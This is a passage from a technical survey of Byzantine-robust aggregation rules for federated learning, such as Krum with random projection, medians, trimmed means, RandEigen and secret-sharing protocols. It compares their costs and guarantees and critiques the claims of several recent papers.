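Krum uses the full updates only to measure distances and to supply the vector it returns. With random projection, the server measures distances between much shorter vectors but still compares every pair of workers. Other rules don't compare pairs, and their computation grows only linearly with the number of workers.

### Measuring distances on short vectors

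The server draws a random matrix P with k rows and d columns, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1/k. Multiplying an update x by P gives a short vector Px of k numbers. For two updates x and y, each entry of Px − Py is a random weighted sum of the coordinate differences, and its square is ‖x−y‖²/k on average. The sum of the k squares therefore estimates the squared distance between x and y. If the entries of P are normally distributed, the estimate has a relative standard deviation of √(2/k), which is 2.2% for k = 4,096, regardless of how many parameters the model has.

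Krum then works as follows:

1. The server receives all n updates.
2. It draws P and computes the n short vectors.
3. It runs Krum on the short vectors.
4. It returns the full update of the winning worker.

Workers must send their updates before they can know P, because the estimate is reliable only for updates that do not depend on P. Since P has far more columns than rows, there are arbitrarily long vectors z with Pz = 0. A Byzantine worker that knows P can add such a z to an ordinary update without changing its short vector. If Krum selects that worker, the server returns the full update including z, so the error has no limit. Drawing a new matrix each round does not help if workers can predict it before they send their updates.

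### How short the vectors can be

By a standard bound, the estimate for one pair is wrong by more than a share ε with a probability of at most 2·exp(−k(ε²−ε³)/4). Adding this up over all pairs shows that every distance is accurate to within ε, with probability 1−δ, if

k ≥ 4 ln(n²/δ) / (ε² − ε³)

The required k grows only with the logarithm of n and does not depend on d.

Accurate distances between pairs are enough to preserve Krum's guarantee. In the proof by Allouah and colleagues, projection can raise the honest workers' scores by a factor of 1+ε and hide a share ε of the winner's true score. The winner's true score is then at most (1+ε)/(1−ε) times the original limit. The rest of the proof uses the full updates and does not change. The coefficient becomes

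κ = (4·(1+ε)/(1−ε) + 2) · (n−f)/(n−2f)

which is Krum's usual 6(n−f)/(n−2f) when ε is zero. For 50 workers and k = 4,096, ε is about 0.12 at 99% confidence, and κ rises by 18%.

Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, use a much stricter condition for their version of this method, Projected Dimensionality Reduction. They require

k ≥ (18/ε²) · (n + 2 ln(2/δ))

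This condition ensures that P keeps the length of every weighted sum of the updates, not just the distances between them. The general proof needs this because it covers any rule that gives each worker a weight based on distances, and those weights depend on P. Krum returns a single update, so it does not need the stronger property. The next table gives both values of k for ε = 0.1 and 99% confidence.

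| Workers | k that keeps all pairwise distances | k required by Zuo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,500 | 109,000 |
| 1,000 | 8,200 | 1.8 million |
| 10,000 | 10,200 | 18 million |
| 1,000,000 | 14,300 | 1.8 billion |

With a million workers, the stricter condition asks for "short" vectors longer than the updates of a billion-parameter model.

### Testing the reported speedup

Zuo and colleagues trained image classifiers with 50 workers, 10% or 30% of them Byzantine, and set k to 4,096. On CIFAR-10, projection reduced Krum's aggregation time from about 7.9 seconds to 0.07 seconds. They prove that projection multiplies the part of the final error caused by Byzantine workers by at most (1+ε)/(1−ε). They describe the speedup as almost free.

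Their condition does not support that description for these settings. With 50 workers, k = 4,096 and 99% confidence in a single round, it gives ε = 0.52 and a factor of 3.1. Covering all 100 rounds raises the factor to 3.5. They also tested k = 1,024 and found Krum about as accurate as with k = 4,096. The condition gives no guarantee for k = 1,024 at this confidence because ε would exceed 1. The argument from pairs gives an ε of about 0.25 for k = 1,024, which raises Krum's κ by less than half.

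A larger problem is that, with 50 updates and k = 4,096, the projection takes about ten times as many operations as the comparison it replaces. By default, one in eight of the kd entries in P is non-zero, so multiplying n updates by P takes about nkd/8 operations, or 512nd. Computing all the distances between the full updates takes n²d, or 50nd. Zuo and colleagues say that the projection takes O(nd) time because P is sparse, but this leaves out the factor of k/8.

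The measured times do not follow this cost. The paper reports Krum's time for nine combinations of k and sparsity, whose projection costs differ by up to a factor of 16. Eight of the times are between 0.065 and 0.071 seconds. The ninth is 0.131 seconds, for a combination with an intermediate projection cost. For the main setting, the main table gives 0.068 seconds, but an appendix table gives 0.132.

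A slow implementation of flat Krum probably explains most of the speedup, and a well-written one might have been as fast as the projected version. ResNet-18, one of the paper's three networks, has about 11 million parameters. Comparing 50 such updates by matrix multiplication takes 2.8 × 10¹⁰ operations, or about 0.03 seconds at 10¹² operations per second. Even VGG16, with 138 million parameters, would take only about a third of a second. But flat Krum took between 7.6 and 9.4 seconds in every test, or at least 6 milliseconds for each of the 1,225 pairs, which would be consistent with a program that handles the pairs one at a time. Zuo and colleagues don't report the hardware, code or timing breakdown needed to confirm this.

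Projection changed Krum's accuracy by between −6 and +10 percentage points, with no clear trend up or down. It lowered Bulyan's accuracy by about 5 to 8 points on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, under three of the four attacks with 30% Byzantine workers. Bulyan needs at least 63 workers to tolerate 15 Byzantine ones, so its guarantee did not apply with or without projection. Its second stage also works coordinate by coordinate, which is impossible on projected vectors because each of their entries mixes all the original coordinates.

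### Cheaper projections

Multiplying by a dense matrix takes about 2nkd operations, so it saves work only if there are more than 2k workers. Several structured matrices are much faster to apply.

CountSketch assigns each coordinate to one of k buckets at random, gives it a random sign and adds it to its bucket. This takes one addition per coordinate, or nd in total. But its errors can be large when a vector has only a few large coordinates. If a Byzantine worker changes two coordinates by the same large amount, there is a 1/(2k) chance that they land in the same bucket with opposite signs and the change disappears from the short vector. With 2,000 Byzantine workers each trying a different pair of coordinates and k = 10,200, at least one succeeds in about 9% of rounds. Adding each coordinate to eight buckets in eight separate tables makes complete cancellation practically impossible, but takes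 eight times as many additions.

The subsampled randomised Hadamard transform (SRHT) flips the signs of the coordinates at random, mixes them all with a fast transform and keeps k of the results. It takes about d log₂ d operations per update.

The table compares the total operations, including the n²k needed to compare the short vectors.

| Method | 50 workers, 11 million parameters, k = 4,096 | 10,000 workers, 1 billion parameters, k = 10,200 |
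|---|---|---|
| Flat Krum | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁷ |
| Dense matrix | 4.6 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| One entry in eight non-zero | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| SRHT | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Eight buckets per coordinate | 4.5 × 10⁹ | 8.1 × 10¹³ |
| CountSketch | 5.7 × 10⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹³ |

With 50 workers, the work that even the fast methods save hardly matters, but with 10,000 they reduce the work by a factor of hundreds or thousands. The server can then spare the roughly 3nd operations needed to recompute the winner's score on the full updates, and it can reject the winner if the projection was misleading.

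The work still grows with the square of n, because the server compares every pair of short vectors. With CountSketch and a billion parameters, these comparisons are most of the work above roughly 100,000 workers. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, comparing short vectors from all 35.5 million Gboard phones at once would take about six hours. At the same speed, flat Krum would take 146 days and two-level Krum less than four minutes.

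The parameters of a neural network layer often form a matrix X, so the server can compress them by multiplying X by a small random matrix on each side, computing S₁XS₂ᵀ. This method, called a Kronecker projection, only requires storing S₁ and S₂. In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026) timed how long it takes to compress and then expand one ResNet-18 update this way, with k at half of d.

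| Projection | GPU, milliseconds | CPU, milliseconds | Peak memory, MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kronecker, normally distributed entries | 6.5 | 155 | 92.5 |
| SRHT, layer by layer | 55.0 | 718 | 181.2 |
| SRHT, whole update | 30.6 | 927 | 644.3 |
| Random sample of coordinates | 3.8 | 374 | 603.4 |

They report 12 seconds and 37 TB for a dense matrix, which must be estimates, since their GPU had 80 GB of memory. They describe CountSketch but did not time it. Their aim was to reduce traffic, so they set k to 5.6 million, about a thousand times what Krum needs for 50 workers. A Kronecker projection also needs a longer output for the same proven accuracy, because S₁ and S₂ must each have enough rows.

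Shestakov and colleagues also prove that the server can project each layer separately. The error in the total squared length is then at most the average of the layers' errors, weighted by each layer's share of the squared length. The server can therefore use shorter outputs for layers that contribute little to the distances. It can also run Krum layer by layer, or weight the layers, and return to the full updates only after choosing which ones to use.

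### The blind spot of coordinate sampling

Comparing a random sample of k coordinates takes even less computation, because the server does not have to read the rest. After rescaling, the sampled squared distance equals the true one on average. But a Byzantine worker can often evade the sample without knowing which coordinates the server will check. If it puts its whole change into one coordinate, the sample misses it with probability 1−k/d, which is 99.96% for k = 4,096 and d = 11 million parameters. Even if the worker changes 1,000 coordinates by any amount, the sample misses all of them in 69% of rounds.

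Real gradients are uneven enough that sampling coordinates can also cause large errors without an attack. Shestakov and colleagues measured the average error in inner products between ResNet-18 gradients, relative to the lengths of the vectors. With half the coordinates, the error was 20% for sampling and 1% to 2% for the Kronecker projection. With a tenth of the coordinates, the errors were 185% and 5% to 6%, respectively. When they trained the model on CIFAR-10 with k at a tenth of d and 60% of workers using false labels, accuracy reached 55% with sampling and 83% to 84% with two kinds of random projection. Without an attack, all three methods reached about 89%.

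### Letting workers send the short vectors

Training survived a Byzantine majority in that experiment because the server compared each worker's gradient with a reference gradient, computed on a small trusted data set, instead of with other workers' gradients. This method, called Grad-BANT, favours workers whose gradients point the same way as the reference. It takes about nk operations on short vectors instead of n²k. The trusted data has to be representative. When it contained images from only two of the ten classes, accuracy never exceeded 16%.

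In Grad-BANT the workers project their own updates, so they must have the matrix before they send anything. This is safe because the server uses only an approximate update Pᵀy, which it rebuilds from each short vector y, so anything hidden in the part of an update that the projection removes can't enter the model. But the rebuilt update is noisy, with an average squared length about d/k + 1 times that of the original. That is a factor of 3 when k is half of d, but about 2,700 for ResNet-18 with k = 4,096. Very short vectors are therefore good enough for choosing a worker but not for replacing its update.

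With Krum, the server could select a worker using short vectors and receive a full update only from that worker. Each worker first sends a cryptographic fingerprint of its update. The server reveals the matrix only after receiving the fingerprints, and the workers then send their short vectors. The selected worker sends its full update, which the server checks against both the fingerprint and the short vector. For 10,000 workers and a billion parameters, the server would receive about 4.4 GB instead of 40 TB, which would take 0.35 seconds instead of 53 minutes over the 100-gigabit link assumed earlier.

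A Byzantine worker can send a short vector that does not match its update. If Krum selects that vector, the server discovers the mismatch, excludes the worker and runs Krum again, which can happen at most f times. Otherwise, the vector is one of the arbitrary inputs that Krum tolerates. The guarantee weakens by a factor of at most (1+ε)/(1−ε). The protocol needs extra exchanges in each round, and the selected worker must still be online when the server asks for its update. Zuo and colleagues do not consider this option, and in their system every worker sends its full update.

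### Medians and trimmed means

The server computes the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean separately for each parameter, from that parameter's n values. Both rules take a small multiple of nd operations if the server selects values without fully sorting them. The server can also save storage by processing the updates in slices, and unlike with Krum, no worker has to resend anything.

Linear cost does not mean a weaker (f, κ) guarantee here. For the trimmed mean, which drops the f largest and f smallest values, take any set S of n−f workers that might be the honest ones, and consider a single coordinate. Suppose b of the n−2f values left after trimming come from outside S. Then at most f−b of the discarded values come from outside S, so at least b of the f largest values belong to S. Replacing the b outside values with these can only raise the average. The trimmed mean is therefore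 at most the mean of some n−2f values from S and, by the same argument at the other end, at least the mean of some other n−2f values from S. Leaving out f of the n−f values in S moves their mean by at most √(f/(n−2f)) standard deviations. Squaring this and adding over the coordinates gives

κ ≤ f/(n−2f)

With 20 Byzantine workers in 100, the trimmed mean has a κ of 0.33, the lowest any rule can achieve, while Krum's κ is at least 1.58.

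A similar counting argument gives n/(n−2f) for the median. At least n/2−f honest values lie on the same side of the honest mean as the median and at least as far away, and the other honest values have to balance them.

The trimmed mean can be unsafe even when κ is low. In this example, its squared error can reach a third of the honest spread, which may exceed the squared gradient when the updates are noisy or the workers' data differ. Its output combines coordinates from many workers, so it may not resemble any worker's update. The trimmed mean also needs a reliable value of f, whereas the median does not use f.

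*Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) restates guarantees for several rules applied after bucketing. Its bound for the median has an extra factor of d that the bounds for Krum and the geometric median lack. The count above has no such factor and also applies to bucket averages, so the factor seems to come from the proof rather than from the median.

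### Geometric median and centred clipping

The server usually finds the geometric median with the Weiszfeld algorithm. The algorithm starts from a guess, measures its distance to every update, and replaces it with a weighted average of the updates in which nearer ones count more. Each iteration takes about 5nd operations, so the method does less arithmetic than Krum if it needs fewer than about n/5 iterations. The triangle inequality shows that the geometric median's κ is at most 4((n−f)/(n−2f))², which is 7.1 when 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine.

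Centred clipping also measures each update's distance from a guess, but shortens any difference longer than a fixed radius before averaging. This again takes about 5nd operations per step. Each Byzantine worker can move the result by at most the radius divided by n. No finite κ holds for a fixed radius, because if all honest updates are identical and lie farther from the guess than the radius, their spread is zero but a single step cannot reach them. The rule therefore depends on a good starting guess and a suitable radius.

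### RandEigen

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) introduced RandEigen, which uses short vectors to look for directions in which the updates have suspiciously high variance. This works because Byzantine updates can move the average far only by pulling it in the same direction, which increases the variance in that direction.

1. The server projects the updates to k = 100 ln d numbers each.
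2. It finds the direction in which the short vectors vary most.
3. It removes each update with a probability proportional to its distance from the mean in that direction. The farthest one always goes.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the largest variance stops changing, too few updates remain or it reaches a fixed number of rounds.
5. It averages the full updates that remain.

Lee and colleagues describe the running time as quasi-linear (proportional to nd apart from logarithmic factors), but those factors are large. For a model with 262,144 parameters, k is about 1,250, so a dense projection takes about 2,500nd operations. Computing Krum's distances takes fewer operations than that for up to 2,500 workers.

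RandEigen's guarantee compares the error with the largest standard deviation of the honest updates in any single direction, whereas κ compares it with their total spread over all directions. If fewer than one worker in 12 is Byzantine and the honest updates satisfy a stability condition, RandEigen's expected error is at most √20·(2/β + 2) times that standard deviation, where β is the Byzantine share. The paper contrasts this bound with the errors of the median, trimmed mean and geometric median, which can grow with √d.

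Updates from n workers can vary in at most n−1 directions around their mean, so when n is smaller than the number of parameters d, the trimmed mean's error bound depends on n rather than d. With 100 workers, eight of them Byzantine, that bound is 2.9 standard deviations, while RandEigen's is 121 on the same scale. With one Byzantine worker, the trimmed mean's bound falls to 1, while RandEigen's rises to 903 because it gets worse as attackers become rarer. At a Byzantine share of 8%, RandEigen has the better proven bound only above about 166,000 workers, though its actual error may be far smaller than its bound.

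### Comparing the rules

The κ values in the table are for 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine.

| Rule | Operations | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Krum | n²d | κ between 1.58 and 7.8 | n ≥ 2f+3, f known |
| Krum on short vectors, k = 4,096 | projection + n²k | κ at most 9.5 (8 by the same proof without projection) | as for Krum, and a matrix drawn after the updates are fixed |
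| Coordinate-wise median | a few times nd | κ at most 1.7 | f < n/2 |
| Trimmed mean | a few times nd | κ = 0.33, the best possible | f < n/2, f known |
| Geometric median | 5nd per iteration | κ at most 7.1 | f < n/2, enough iterations |
| Centred clipping | 5nd per step | no finite κ for a fixed radius | good starting guess and radius |
| RandEigen | about 200nd·ln d, plus filtering | expected error within √20·(2/β + 2) standard deviations in the worst direction | β < 1/12, stable honest updates |

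No single method performed best in every experiment. Zuo and colleagues tested Krum and the geometric median without projection on CIFAR-100, with 50 workers whose data differed moderately. In the "Fall of Empires" attack, Byzantine workers sent the honest mean multiplied by −0.1.

| Attack | Byzantine share | Accuracy, Krum | Accuracy, geometric median | Time, Krum | Time, geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
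| Random noise | 30% | 32.0% | 58.5% | 8.2 s | 0.9 s |
| A Little Is Enough | 30% | 31.0% | 58.3% | 8.2 s | 0.9 s |
| Reversed and enlarged gradients | 30% | 29.9% | 21.6% | 8.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Fall of Empires | 10% | 32.4% | 52.5% | 8.3 s | 3.4 s |
| Fall of Empires | 30% | 29.3% | did not converge | 8.3 s | 10.3 s |

The geometric median was far more accurate under most of these attacks, probably because it combines many updates while Krum returns one. It failed under the two strongest, and its time rose from 0.9 to 10.3 seconds, longer than Krum's, presumably because the attack made it need more iterations. Attackers can therefore slow down a rule whose running time is linear only per iteration. Krum's times are probably inflated, as explained above, so its disadvantage in speed is uncertain.

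Shestakov and colleagues tested centred clipping on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of which sent random vectors. It reached 12% accuracy, close to guessing, and 13% with bucketing. Three rules that use trusted data reached 86% to 90%, and Grad-BANT reached 62%. In most of the paper's other comparisons, a majority of the workers are Byzantine, which no rule without trusted data is designed to withstand.

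Lee and colleagues compared RandEigen with two older filtering rules, using 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, to train a model with about 262,000 parameters. RandEigen took 2.1 to 2.8 seconds per round, compared with 32 to 42 seconds for the older rules and less than 0.01 seconds for plain averaging. It also kept 93% accuracy on MNIST under HiDRA, an attack that reduced both older rules to about 10%. HiDRA exploits the fixed thresholds in the older rules and the way they split updates into chunks of 1,000 coordinates to save memory, and RandEigen uses neither.

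The timings do not confirm linear growth. RandEigen took only 1.6 to 1.8 seconds with 20 workers training BERT, a language model with 512 times as many parameters, although the updates should have contained about 100 times as many numbers in total. If the server aggregated all the parameters, a cost proportional to nd cannot explain these times.

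## Computing distances privately or without a central server

In the methods described so far, the server reads the workers' updates or shortened versions of them. In federated learning, this can defeat the purpose of keeping data on the workers' devices. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that infer private attributes from updates or reconstruct the training data. Workers can hide their updates and still let a server compare them, but each private comparison takes far more resources than an ordinary one.

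### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without learning any single update. In the version Bonawitz and colleagues introduced in 2017, every pair of workers agrees on a random vector, called a mask. One worker adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the sum.

Suppose three workers have the updates 4, 7 and 1. Workers 1 and 2 share the mask 20, workers 1 and 3 share 35, and workers 2 and 3 share 12. They send 4 + 20 + 35 = 59, 7 − 20 + 12 = −1 and 1 − 35 − 12 = −46. The sum is 12, the same as without masks. A real system calculates modulo a large number, which makes each masked update look completely random.

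Krum cannot use these masked updates because masking changes the distances between them. The squared distance between the first two workers' updates is 9 before masking and 3,600 after. The server can compute only the plain average and cannot identify which worker sent an outlier.

### Distances from secret shares

Secret sharing splits a number into pieces, called shares, that reveal nothing unless enough of them come together. In Shamir's scheme, the worker hides its update in a random polynomial. Distances between hidden updates then take four steps:

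1. Worker i draws z random vectors and forms fᵢ(x) = gᵢ + x·r₁ + … + x^z·r_z, where gᵢ is its update.
2. It sends every other worker the value of this polynomial at a different point x. Any z workers together still learn nothing about gᵢ.
3. For each pair of updates, every worker computes the squared distance between the two shares it holds and sends the result to the server.
4. These results lie on a polynomial of degree 2z. The server reconstructs it, and its value at x = 0 is the true squared distance.

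For example, one worker hides the update 3 as 3 + 4x and another hides 5 as 5 + x. Three workers hold the shares at x = 1, 2 and 3.

| x | Share of 3 | Share of 5 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 7 | 16 |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 49 |

The degree-2 polynomial through the last column equals 3·1 − 3·16 + 49 = 4 at x = 0, which is (3 − 5)². Its other coefficients could still reveal something about the updates, so the workers add a random polynomial that is zero at x = 0.

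The server no longer computes any distances, but every worker now compares all the pairs, so the total arithmetic rises from n²d to about n³d operations. Traffic also grows, because each of the n workers sends every other worker a share as long as the model, and the numbers in it must be longer to fit the largest possible distance. With 1,000 workers, a billion parameters and updates rounded to 1,024 levels, each number takes about 9 bytes. Every worker then receives 9 TB of shares, which would take more than eight days at 100 megabits per second. The distance results add only 4.5 MB per worker.

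### A protocol for workers with different data

Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, combine this method with nearest neighbour mixing. Sending the distance results takes traffic of order n² per worker. The protocol requires

n > max{3f, 2(z + f)}

where z is the number of workers that may pool their shares to spy on others. The server needs 2z + 1 correct results to reconstruct a distance and two more for each wrong one, which gives the second limit. The first comes from verifiable secret sharing, which stops Byzantine workers from handing out inconsistent shares. With 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, the protocol protects against up to 29 spying workers.

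After computing the distances, the server finds the n−f nearest updates for each worker. It obtains their sum by private information retrieval, a technique for reading stored data without revealing which items were read. The workers mask these sums so the server cannot read them either. The server returns the masked sums to the workers as new shares. The workers then compute a second set of distances, which the server uses to run Krum.

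Most of this second half seems unnecessary. As with unencrypted mixing, the server can run Krum first and then retrieve only the winning sum. The pairwise distances are enough for this, because if weights wᵢ add up to zero, then

‖Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ‖² = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

and the difference between two sums of n−f updates has this form.

The server learns all the pairwise distances and the final result. The distances show which workers have similar data. The workers learn which of them the server selected, although an extra round of private retrieval can hide this. The privacy guarantee does not hold if the server colludes with any worker, because the workers know the masks.

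Mixing also avoids revealing any single worker's update, because its output is an average of n−f updates. Krum reveals the whole update it selects, even if everything else is kept private. Two earlier protocols, BREA (2020) and ByzSecAgg (2023), avoid exposing a single update by using Multi-Krum, but they reveal the pairwise distances to the server. The table compares the order of their traffic, where p is the number of pieces into which ByzSecAgg divides each update.

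| Protocol | Traffic per worker | Traffic at the server | Basis of privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREA | dn + n² | dn + n³ | a hard mathematical problem |
| ByzSecAgg | dn/p + n² | dn/p + n³ | a hard mathematical problem |
| Egger and Bitar | dn² + n² | dn² + n³ | holds against unlimited computing power |

With 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine and 10 spying, p can be as high as 20. The 2025 protocol provides stronger privacy, but its verifiable sharing requires about n times as much traffic as BREA.

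Egger and Bitar trained a small classifier on MNIST with 40 workers that held very different data, and ten of the workers were Byzantine. They report each run's highest accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | Multi-Krum, as in BREA and ByzSecAgg | Multi-Krum with mixing | Krum with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | 86.1 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| Fall of Empires | 45.5 | 60.0 | 52.2 |
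| Reversed gradients | 52.8 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| False labels | 87.1 | 89.3 | 89.7 |

Mixing helped considerably against two of the attacks and little against the others. The paper reports no running times.

Workers can reduce d, the number of values each one sends, by replacing the gradient with measurements of how much their error changes when the model moves in a few random directions that all workers know. For an MNIST classifier, 64 such numbers replaced 7,840, with similar accuracy under most attacks. Egger and Bitar used only five numbers per round to fine-tune a language model with 355 million parameters on 15 workers, but training took 20,000 rounds.

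### Projecting before the private comparison

Zhang and colleagues move the work from the workers to two servers. Each worker splits its update into two random-looking vectors that add up to it and sends one to each server. This protects the update as long as the servers follow the protocol and do not collude.

The servers can add hidden numbers without exchanging messages, but they must communicate for every multiplication. Comparing all pairs of workers takes about n²d/2 multiplications. For 32 workers and a model of 11 million parameters, that is 5.5 billion multiplications, for which the servers exchanged 16 TB, or about 3,000 bytes each. The private comparison took more than four hours, while a server performing 10¹² operations per second would take about a hundredth of a second without encryption.

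The ABBR framework shortens the updates by random projection before comparing them. Both servers know the projection matrix, so each can project its own half of every update using only additions. They compare and rank the short vectors privately, then add up the accepted full updates. This reduces the number of multiplications from order n²d to order n² log n. The table gives the measured totals for Multi-Krum.

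| Workers | Parameters | Time without projection | Time with projection | Traffic without projection | Traffic with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 million | 16 minutes | 25 seconds | 911 GB | 0.27 GB |
| 32 | 11 million | 4.1 hours | 2.2 minutes | 16,100 GB | 3.7 GB |
| 128 | 266,000 | 2.2 hours | 5.4 minutes | 6,260 GB | 86 GB |
| 128 | 11 million | stopped after 8.3 hours | 15 minutes | not measured | 86 GB |

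With 32 workers and the larger model, traffic fell 4,400-fold but time fell only 113-fold. The projection probably explains the gap, since it takes about 820 billion additions on each server. CountSketch would need far fewer, and it works on hidden updates because it only adds and subtracts coordinates.

Zhang and colleagues chose the length of the short vectors so that any given distance is accurate to within 10% with high probability. With 32 workers this probability is about 99%, but there are 496 pairs, so some errors may be larger. The bound that covers all pairs at once gives accuracy to within about 15% for their vectors of 2,332 numbers. Using the short vectors changed the accuracy of models trained with Multi-Krum by at most 0.3 percentage points across their main tests, which had ten workers per round. They ran these tests without encryption. In the projected version they also shortened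 unusually long updates, which could have hidden some selection errors.

### Verifying the servers' work

ABBR assumes that both servers calculate correctly, but *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) requires only one honest server out of two or more. Each server handles part of the coordinates. Workers encrypt their updates with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, and multiply them by a secret factor r. The servers compute the squared differences under encryption and decrypt them together. All the distances are then r² times too large, which does not change Krum's ranking.

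Each worker publishes a commitment g^u for every coordinate u of its update, where g is a public number, so that other servers can check the squared differences against these commitments. The table gives the traffic in GB for two servers and only 100,000 parameters. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes on trusted data.

| Workers | Krum | Trimmed mean | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
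| 10 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 3.22 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 13.03 | 2.26 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 26.18 | 5.92 | 0.53 |

For 100 workers, Krum's traffic is about 330 times the size of the plain updates. At that ratio, a model with a billion parameters would require 130 TB of traffic. The figure for 200 workers looks too low. They form four times as many pairs as 100 workers, which should produce about 52 GB, and the paper does not explain the difference. Kasyap and colleagues call Krum's delays prohibitive at large scale. The speedups they highlight, up to 100-fold over an earlier system, are for a simple limit on the size of updates, not for Krum.

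The commitments also undermine the system's privacy. If workers round each coordinate to 16 bits, anyone can compute g^u for all 65,536 possible values and look up the one that matches. The security proof relies on g^u being hard to reverse, but this protects only numbers from an enormous range. Adding a secret random number to each commitment would fix this, but the verification would also have to change.

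### Comparing sums of small groups

Grouping is a compromise with much less overhead. The workers in each group use secure aggregation, and the server compares only the group sums. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARE, a 2021 system of this kind that forms the groups at random and applies a robust rule to their averages. Each worker sends one masked update, and the server calculates distances without encryption.

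Larger groups hide individual updates better, but one Byzantine worker then spoils more honest updates. If honest updates are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, knowing the average of s updates removes 1/s of the uncertainty about any one of them, measured as variance. The next table compares this share with Krum's worst-case tolerance when it is applied to the group averages, for 10,000 workers.

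| Group size | Groups | Uncertainty removed about one update | Byzantine workers tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 20% | 998 (10%) |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 498 (5%) |
| 25 | 400 | 4% | 198 (2%) |
| 100 | 100 | 1% | 48 (0.5%) |
| 500 | 20 | 0.2% | 8 (0.08%) |

Halving what the server learns also roughly halves the tolerance for Byzantine workers. The model overestimates privacy, because a distinctive update can remain recognisable in a large sum. Byzantine workers that collude with the server can also subtract their own updates from the sum, so that each honest member's update is hidden only by those of the other honest members.

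Redrawing the groups each round limits attackers who can switch between workers, but it can also weaken privacy because the server receives a new set of sums each time. If a worker's updates change slowly, the server can combine many overlapping sums to estimate that worker's contribution.

Running private Multi-Krum inside the groups would avoid much of the loss in tolerance. Krum across the group results would then tolerate close to a quarter of the workers being Byzantine, and the server would see only averages of the selected updates. Based on the traffic Zhang and colleagues measured, about 310 groups of 32 workers would send a total of 1.1 TB for a model with 11 million parameters. Scaling up their result for 128 workers suggests that comparing all 10,000 workers without groups would take more than 500 TB. Zhang and colleagues did not test this combination of private Multi-Krum and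 grouping.

### Giskard

Touat and colleagues designed Giskard for networks without a central server. They consider Krum unsuitable because its comparisons and selection take a lot of computation to do privately and do not break down into small sums. Giskard approximates the coordinate-wise median by counting.

For each coordinate, the system announces a trial value. Every worker answers 1 if its own number is at most that value and 0 otherwise. If at least ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 workers answer 1, the median is no higher than the trial value, and otherwise it is higher. Each trial halves the search range. In the earlier example with the numbers 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 5 and 5, a search from −8 to 8 tries 0, 4, 2, 1, 1.5 and 1.25, which places the median, 1.2, between 1 and 1.25.

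Small random committees of workers collect the answers as secret shares. They check that each answer is 0 or 1, add up the answers and pass the totals up a tree of committees. A Byzantine worker can therefore change a count by at most one. The committee at the top adds random noise and reveals only the noisy total.

In a tree of Krum, each level selects a winner and can lose information from honest workers. Giskard's tree only adds numbers, so before noise is added, the total is the same as if one server had counted every answer. However, fewer than a quarter of each committee's members can be Byzantine, which limits the whole system to f < n/4, half the median's limit.

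Touat and colleagues describe experiments with up to a million participants, but they calculated the traffic at that size from a model instead of running the full system. The calculation covers a single parameter and ten trial values. With 10% Byzantine workers, the busiest worker sends and receives 392 GB in a network of 1,000 and 1.99 TB in a network of a million, about five times as much traffic for a thousand times as many workers. With 1% Byzantine workers, a single committee serving all million workers would need up to 722 times as much traffic per member.

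This overhead is still far too high for training. It grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model with 10 million parameters would require about 20 exabytes per round from the busiest worker. Generating the noise accounts for 89.5% of the overhead in the largest network, but leaving it out would still not make the system practical.

Giskard's accuracy tests used unencrypted calculations. With 100 workers, 25 of them Byzantine, its median reached 97% accuracy on MNIST under the Fall of Empires attack when workers had similar data. When their data was very different, it reached 18%, compared with 47% for the trimmed mean.

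A larger test with 11,850 workers, 24% of them Byzantine, measured the benefit of adding noise to the totals instead of to each update. Under the same attack, Giskard reached 63% accuracy on handwritten characters, compared with 10% for a median of individually noised updates. This comparison used ε = 100, which allows one worker's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰, so the formal privacy guarantee is almost meaningless. At ε = 10, where the factor is about 22,000, Giskard reached about 91% accuracy when attackers reversed their updates, roughly 56 percentage points more than the methods that add noise to each update.
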